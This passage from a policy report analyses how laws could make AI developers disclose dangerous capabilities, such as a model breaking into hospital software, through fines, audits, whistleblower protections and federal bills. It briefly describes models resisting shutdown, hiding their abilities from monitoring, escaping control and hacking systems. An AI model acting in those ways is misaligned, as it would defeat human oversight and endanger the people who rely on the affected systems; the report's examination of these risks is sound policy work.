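With Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chances are 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a fix and 37% for testing it. Shipping takes one more week. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's chances fall to 22% and 14%. For one flaw, ignoring attacks based on a shipped fix, those figures give:

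| Who has Mythos Preview? | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a fix after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing the model to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it puts attackers further ahead because defenders have more steps to complete. Defenders finish first only if they get the model before attackers do.

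In the full game, with two flaws, the developer's best choice is a head start of 24 weeks, compared with 12 weeks when there is only one flaw. The 24-week head start lowers attacks from 0.34 per week under immediate public release to 0.27, a fall of about a fifth. Mosk's data are too sparse to confirm or exclude an effect of that size.

The game's comparison of the release options is more convincing than the number of days it gives for the head start. The game has at most three flaws and one defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got. In the game, the attacker cannot steal the model, and no rival developer releases a similar one. The cost of delay is an assumption, and a higher cost would shorten the head start.

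The estimated chances of success are also unreliable, because they come from five simulated experts all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the paper varied those chances within the panel's range of disagreement, some head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. But five personas of one model probably share its mistakes, so the true uncertainty is likely to be greater.

A head start of 168 days is about five and a half months, and the Chinese models trailed by four to seven months. Defenders might therefore lose their advantage before the developer planned to end it, which makes an early report more valuable. A defender who joins in the third month may already have missed most of the useful time.

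### Trade secrets

Developers will object that reports expose valuable secrets. The Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and trade secrets can count as property.

A recent case about medicines suggests how courts might treat the objection that publishing trade secrets is a taking of private property. Oregon requires drug makers to report pricing information to a state agency, which publishes most of it but may publish trade secrets only if that is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the law in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025). According to FindLaw, the judges considered the companies' reasonable expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action, and rejected the claim that every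 publication of a trade secret under the law would be a taking.

The industry association PhRMA (2026) asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it leaves drug makers with no protection against publication. Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* listed the petition as pending.

An AI law can avoid much of this dispute by keeping technical details with the authority. A trade-secret claim should limit who else sees a detail, but it should not let a developer withhold it from the authority. In the hospital case, the developer might legitimately protect the way it trained the model or built its testing tools. It should not be able to protect the fact that the model broke into the program, because the authority can't do its job without knowing that.

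### Can the government make a company speak?

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also limits the government's power to make companies publish statements. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for laws that tell someone what to say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely survives.
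- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and not go further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a Supreme Court case, applies to purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures. Most laws survive it.

Elon Musk's xAI is testing the limits of mandatory disclosure in a lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj's *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), the company argues that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

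Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI might still win later. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November, so AB 2013 remains in force (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

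A climate ruling from the same court may be a closer guide for reports on dangerous capabilities. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California keep requiring companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that the state probably violated the First Amendment by also requiring them to disclose emissions from suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court considered the risk reports non-commercial because they required subjective assessments.

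By analogy, the law could probably require a developer to publish that its model broke into a particular kind of program in a test, since that is a fact about its own product. A duty to publish an opinion on whether the model threatens society would be easier to challenge. Disclosure is also harder to justify for an unreleased model, because nobody is deciding whether to buy it. The state could answer that investors care about the test result, an argument that helped save the emissions rule.

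A law that requires confidential reports should be easier to defend under the First Amendment, since making companies inform only the people who can act is less likely to go further than necessary. The authority could also write the public summary itself, because the First Amendment restricts what the government can make a company say but does not stop officials from describing what they have learned.

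The sample law's catch-all condition, that a model has "materially increased the risk of severe harm", is the most open to challenge because it requires a judgment. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of a challenge by asking for the underlying test results and letting officials draw the conclusion.

### Classified information and foreign governments

Classifying a report protects it from spies but can also keep it from the people it is meant to help. Hospital administrators and programmers at small software companies rarely have security clearances. Officials should therefore keep classified material out of the warnings they write for defenders from the start, and classify only the details that would help an attacker.

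Nuclear weapons are a special case. If a model works out information that the US government treats as secret, the testers might break the law just by receiving or passing on the answer. A reporting law should give them a secure channel and explicitly allow them to use it.

The hospital program may also run in dozens of countries. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries once they have agreed how to protect it. The EU's AI Office could then pass a developer's report to the US or UK government, which might otherwise not receive it. But the provision doesn't require sharing, and a country without such an agreement can't receive reports this way.

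Arnold and Llerena also criticise US state laws that restrict what agencies can do with developers' assessments of internal use. A state agency might learn of a danger to hospitals nationwide and be unable to tell the federal officials best placed to respond.

Information about the flaw may cross borders whatever governments agree. If the program's maker sells it in China, the industry ministry there would probably learn of the flaw weeks before a fix is ready, because Chinese rules require the maker to report it within two days. The same rules bar people from sharing the details with foreign organisations other than the maker, so a Chinese researcher who found the flaw could warn an American maker but not India's cyber-incident agency. That is a good reason to separate the two parts of the developer's report, since the maker needs to know about the flaw but not what else the model can do.

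### Can the authority be trusted with secrets?

Confidential reports give a small group of officials a lot of power. Those officials might leave warnings unread, as happened with thousands of chemical notices at the EPA, or favour companies they know. An intelligence agency might prefer to leave a flaw unfixed so it could exploit it against foreign targets. The authority's collection of reports on dangerous AI models would also be an obvious target for thieves.

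Publishing everything would be worse in the hospital case, at least until the fix had reached most hospitals. But public scrutiny is valuable. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, quickly raised important questions about the Hugging Face break-in. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies keep too much information about their AI systems to themselves. A law that only required companies to report this information confidentially to the government would not meet that objection.

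The law can reduce the need to trust the officials who receive reports. If a flaw is reported directly to the software's maker, an intelligence agency can't leave it unpatched by withholding the report. The clearing house should be outside the intelligence services. A second body, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, should be able to read the full reports and check how long officials took to act. The authority should store only what it needs and inspect the most sensitive records at the developer's offices.

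Secrecy should also expire. The law could require a public summary 180 days after each report. To delay it, the authority would have to give the second body a written reason and renew it every 90 days. In the hospital case, the summary would normally appear on day 187, almost three months after the last hospital installed the fix. It could state that a developer's unreleased model had broken into widely used hospital software, when the authority learned of it, and how long the repair took. Readers might guess which developer it was, but they could also see whether the officials had done their job.

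## What would make developers report truthfully, and what powers should follow a report?

A developer that might have a dangerous model can test it and report the result, test it and hide the result, or not test it. Some companies will report because they think it is right, but a disclosure law also has to work on companies that are short of money or afraid of falling behind. Reporting honestly has to leave those companies better off than hiding the result or not testing.

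### When does hiding a danger pay?

Suppose that reporting the hospital test would delay a model's release and cost its developer $20 million. If the developer hides the result, the authorities have a 20% chance of finding out, and they would then fine it $1 million. Hiding the result costs an average of $200,000, which is a hundredth of the cost of reporting it. The two choices cost the same when:

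fine = cost of reporting ÷ chance of detection = $20 million ÷ 0.2 = $100 million

The table compares that figure with the maximum penalties for breaking reporting rules. It includes two U.S. House bills introduced on 23 July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Average cost at a 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 |
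| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeated violation | $600,000 |
| EU AI Act, for a company with €10 billion in turnover | €300 million | €60 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million a day | $20 million after 100 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million a day | $20 million after 50 days |

The state penalties are far too small to change this developer's decision. The EU's maximum penalty is large enough, and so are the daily penalties in the bills if the concealment lasts for months. But companies rarely pay the maximum. DuPont, for example, settled with the EPA for less.

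Exposure can also drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. If the resulting losses came to $100 million, they would affect the decision whether to report as much as a $100 million fine would. But they may come very late. The $671 million settlement over DuPont's contaminated water came 36 years after the blood tests that the company hid. To a manager who discounts future costs by 7% a year, $671 million in 36 years is worth about $59 million today, even if the payment is certain.

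Legislators can also make reporting cheaper or detection more likely:

| Cost of reporting | Fine needed at 20% detection | At 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (paperwork only) | $250,000 | $62,500 |
| $20 million (a short delay) | $100 million | $25 million |
| $500 million (a long suspension) | $2.5 billion | $625 million |

If filing a report takes only staff time, even California's fine is large enough to encourage truthful reporting. So a law should not delay a release merely because the developer has filed a report. The bottom row is more worrying, because the developer with the most dangerous model has the most to lose from telling the truth.

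### Why a higher fine can encourage ignorance

Suppose a legislature raises the fine to $150 million. Hiding a bad result now costs a developer $30 million on average, so a developer that has one will report it. But a developer that never ran the test has no result to hide, so the fine doesn't apply to it.

If the test has a 10% chance of finding a danger, running it costs the developer an average of $2 million, or 10% of the $20 million cost of delay. Under the old $1 million fine, the developer could test and hide any bad result. Under the new fine, it can save that $2 million by not testing. A heavy penalty for concealment may therefore reduce testing unless the law also requires it.

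The penalty for skipping a required test can be much smaller. An inspector can easily check whether the test record exists, so the chance of detection might be 80%. A fine of $2.5 million would then cancel the $2 million saving. This fine is above California's maximum but below New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

### Minimum tests and records

The EU already requires state-of-the-art testing of the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks like those in SB 53. The bill lists no particular tests, so its effect would depend heavily on how demanding the Under Secretary was.

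The main objection is that official tests go out of date and companies learn to pass them. A law can reduce this problem by regulating effort as well as results. It could require a developer to give its model at least the time and tools a capable attacker could obtain, to test before internal deployment, and to write down what it left out. In the hospital case, a ten-minute attempt would break that rule even if the official tests were a year old.

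A law that requires testing would also need to require companies to keep records. Otherwise, a company could delete an alarming result and run the test again in a weaker form. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights and telemetry, the automatic record of what a system did. But that duty begins only when the government issues an emergency order, which it can do only after an incident. The duty would have to begin with the test to protect evidence of a capability.

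Developers could object that thieves might steal stored hacking logs and use them. That is a good reason to let developers delete a working exploit once the software's maker has fixed the flaw. They could still keep a record of the model's instructions, the time it was given and the result. The law could also make developers log each test before it starts, so that an inspector would notice a missing result. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

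### Independent audits

An auditor can find what a company has hidden, and can notice what it never looked for. California's governor signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work:

- **AB 1405** requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must describe the limits of each audit and keep their records for at least ten years.
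- **SB 813** lets auditors with proven expertise apply for a higher status, that of an independent verification organisation.

Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards, but legislators removed the commission in August. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the change and new wording clarifying that audits were optional. A company with something to hide can skip the audit and give up only a modest benefit under the law, which makes having had an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model.

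The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether those frameworks were good enough. The verifier would see unredacted records, cover internal use as well as released models, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

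One provision comes close to requiring disclosure before harm. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, the verifier would have to tell the government within seven days. In the hospital case, a verifier that read the test record might decide the developer's safeguards were no longer adequate. The government would then learn of the capability before any incident. But if the verifier thought the safeguards were still adequate, it would not have to make an urgent report.

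BSA argues that impact assessments and risk-management programmes can hold companies to account without the problems of outside audits. These tools are useful to an honest company, but they do not help an official detect a dishonest one. A better objection to outside audits is that the developer chooses and pays its own verifier, which may fear losing a valuable client. The bill bars verifiers from having ties to the industry and lets the government revoke their licences if the models they approved prove inadequately protected. It also protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which frees them to report bad news but gives them less reason to be careful. The government could address the conflict of interest more directly by collecting fees from developers and assigning the verifiers itself.

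The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill by arguing that private specialists have more capacity than a government department. That is probably true today, but someone in government still has to be able to tell a good audit from a bad one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill on this point and also notes that officials could raise the computation threshold for a frontier model but never lower it.

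### Whistleblowers

The testers in the hospital case know what happened, whatever their employer reports. If one of them would probably speak up, the developer can no longer assume that the chance of detection is only 20%.

California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill that also included whistleblower protections, released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced a month later, omits those protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the omission odd because the bill would set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report an incident. An employee could use the channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

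Companies worry that an employee will misread a result or give away trade secrets. Both risks are much smaller when the law protects confidential reports to an authority without extending that protection to newspaper leaks. The authority can ask the company for its side before acting, and a mistaken warning takes up a few days of some officials' time.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone who expects never to work in the industry again. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Under such a scheme, small fines would limit rewards as well as weaken deterrence. If California paid the same share of its maximum fine of $1 million, the largest award would be $300,000, less than many frontier AI researchers earn in a year.

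### Safe harbours

The AI Kill Switch Act contains a mild safe harbour. When setting a fine, officials would have to consider whether the company voluntarily disclosed the violation, and a minor violation that the company corrected within 30 days would not count.

A safe harbour for developers who report dangers needs limits. Otherwise a reckless company could report a danger, release the model anyway and use the report as a defence when somebody sued. The safe harbour could protect a developer from fines for the mistake it reports, such as a badly configured sandbox, and stop victims' lawyers from using the report itself to prove negligence. It should not cover false or late reports, or deliberate violations. Victims should still be able to claim compensation and obtain the underlying test records, and officials should still be able to restrict the model.

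Leniency gives a company little reason to report if it doesn't expect to be caught. DuPont withheld its blood test results even when the EPA offered to cap its penalties. A safe harbour therefore needs audits or whistleblowers to support it.

It is also less relevant to the hospital test, where there was no violation to forgive and the developer mainly fears what the authority will do next.

### What could an authority do with a report?

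The mildest response is to ask for more information. In the hospital case, an official might ask whether the model can break into other programs. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could obtain a verifier's unredacted report and supporting material.

Officials may also want to see the model for themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could order an extra assessment by a licensed verifier at any time, including to check a significant change in risk. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the government run the tests. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up standardised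 tests, some of them classified, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The tests would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure. A developer would have to take part before deploying its model.

That bill comes closest to solving the problem of developers not knowing what their models can do, because the government could find a capability that the developer had missed. Its weakness is that a developer that used a model only internally might not need to submit it for months, if ever.

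The bills cover warnings to others in much less detail. Under the FRONTIER Act, only officials with a specific need to know could read developers' incident reports and risk summaries, though state attorneys general could ask to receive them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to tell its users about an emergency order. Neither bill sets out how officials should warn a software maker or a hospital that has never used the model. This omission is serious in the hospital case because a warning might protect more patients than any restriction on the developer.

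The last step is to restrict the model. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. He complains that when officials took this step against Anthropic in June 2026, they had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill asks the Department of Homeland Security to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

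But the government could give such an order only after a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. These incidents are:

- interference by a model with an instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that nobody intended

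The hospital test is none of these, so the bill would give officials no power to limit the model's use, even if they received a full account of the test.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use without waiting for an incident, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order. An order could be narrow, so in the hospital case it might let a few staff keep using the model to find flaws while barring everyone else. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

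The word "imminent" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A government lawyer could argue that the risk is present today even if the disaster is years away. Congress should say more clearly how soon and how likely the harm must be, so that developers can decide what to report.

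### Where the federal proposals stand

No federal law on frontier AI reporting had passed by early December 2026. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

| Proposal | What would reach the government | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports within 72 hours, quarterly summaries of internal risks, verifiers' reports | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
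| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports within 15 days | Introduced in the House |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The government's own test results | Introduced in the Senate |
| Senate negotiations | Evidence of reasonable precautions, on request | No published text |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposals | Independent evaluations and information on how companies use AI to build AI | Advocacy proposals |

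The FRONTIER Act would fix two faults in the state laws. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would clearly have qualified. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a cyber weapon, which could cover a gang that uses a model as a tool. The hospital test would still not count as an incident. The developer would have to publish a report when it released the model, and if it left out details of the test, it would have to send the government an unredacted copy, but that could be months after the test.

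Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar over a duty of care for AI developers, Reuters reported in September. The Commerce Secretary could demand evidence that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products. The draft would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to demand evidence could partly solve the problem of ignorance, since a company that had run no tests would have little evidence to offer. But that power alone would not require developers to volunteer bad news.

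Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. In November, Cruz said he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies want Congress to go further. In a September letter to the Senate, they asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. In October the group proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026). That would give officials information about internal deployment, which most reporting rules barely cover.

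*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump may not sign a strong bill, since he said in September that existing powers were adequate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas to include or whether to override state laws.

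### Would a federal law replace the state ones?

A weak federal law could leave the public with less information than it has now. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. The ban would cover requirements to disclose test results to a state and to report any event in a model's development that bears on its potential to cause catastrophic harm.

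So the bill would bar states from requiring a developer to report the hospital test, without requiring that report itself. States would lose their best way to get disclosure before harm occurs, and no federal requirement would replace it. The June draft would have limited the override to three years, but the July text sets no end date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected even to three years, calling it "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

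The industry's case for a single national rule is strongest for paperwork, because a developer gains nothing by reporting the same incident on three forms with three deadlines. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That argument is weaker here because rules for frontier developers apply to very few small businesses.

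On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text ten days later. Lau and colleagues add that the revision would expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. A floor would let a state test capability reports while Congress watched the results. To limit duplication, states could accept a copy of the federal report and ask only for what it left out.

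### Do strong powers discourage reporting?

Whether developers report truthfully depends partly on how often the authority uses its power to restrict a model after a report. Suppose it does so after one report in 20, and each restriction costs the developer $20 million in delays. A report then costs the developer $1 million on average. If a developer that fails to report has a 20% chance of being caught, a $5 million fine is enough to make reporting worthwhile. If every report led to a restriction, the fine would have to be $100 million.

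A developer usually has some idea how alarming its own finding is, so it won't base its decision on that average. If it expects a suspension that will cost $500 million, it will weigh the expected penalty for silence against that amount. Deterring it would take a fine of $2.5 billion, and no state fine comes close. It makes more sense to rely on people the developer does not control, such as auditors and whistleblowers, than to weaken the authority's powers, because a truthful report of the worst danger would lead to nothing if the authority could not act on it. Criminal penalties for executives who knowingly hide a listed capability would also help, because the executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

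Clear limits on the government's powers would also make developers more likely to report, because they would know the worst that could follow. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could get a hearing and a decision within 30 days of asking, and the Secretary would have to state what the developer must do to get the order lifted. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which should rule out another improvised export order.

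### Should the same body receive reports and punish?

In US aviation, pilots report near misses to an agency that cannot punish them. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let one department receive incident reports, investigate, issue orders and impose fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive reports, and the Attorney General would have to go to court for penalties. But state attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports and sue over violations, so a developer's lawyers would assume that anything the company filed might reach a prosecutor.

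Separating the technical office that receives reports from the enforcers would help most with escapes and other near misses, where the developer has made a mistake and fears punishment. The office could promise not to pass an honest, timely report to the enforcers for use in a penalty case. The enforcers could still investigate the event with evidence they found themselves, and could punish false or missing reports. Some violations would go unpunished, but that seems acceptable in exchange for hearing about dozens of escapes instead of the few that outsiders happen to notice.

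Separation helps less when a report concerns a capability. The developer in the hospital case fears a delay more than a fine. A complete barrier would also be dangerous, because the technical office that reads the report must be able to alert whoever can restrict the model. The law could instead let that office pass on the facts only when they meet a published threshold, and require it to tell the developer when it does so.

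In the hospital case, the technical office would ask for the test records and have its own staff repeat the test. Meanwhile, the program's maker would work on a fix, and hospitals would get a general warning to check their backups. If the developer kept the model on a secure system with a few authorised users, the office would have no reason to refer the case. But if the developer planned to release the model next week without safeguards against hacking, the office would send the facts to the official who could postpone the release until hospitals had installed the fix.
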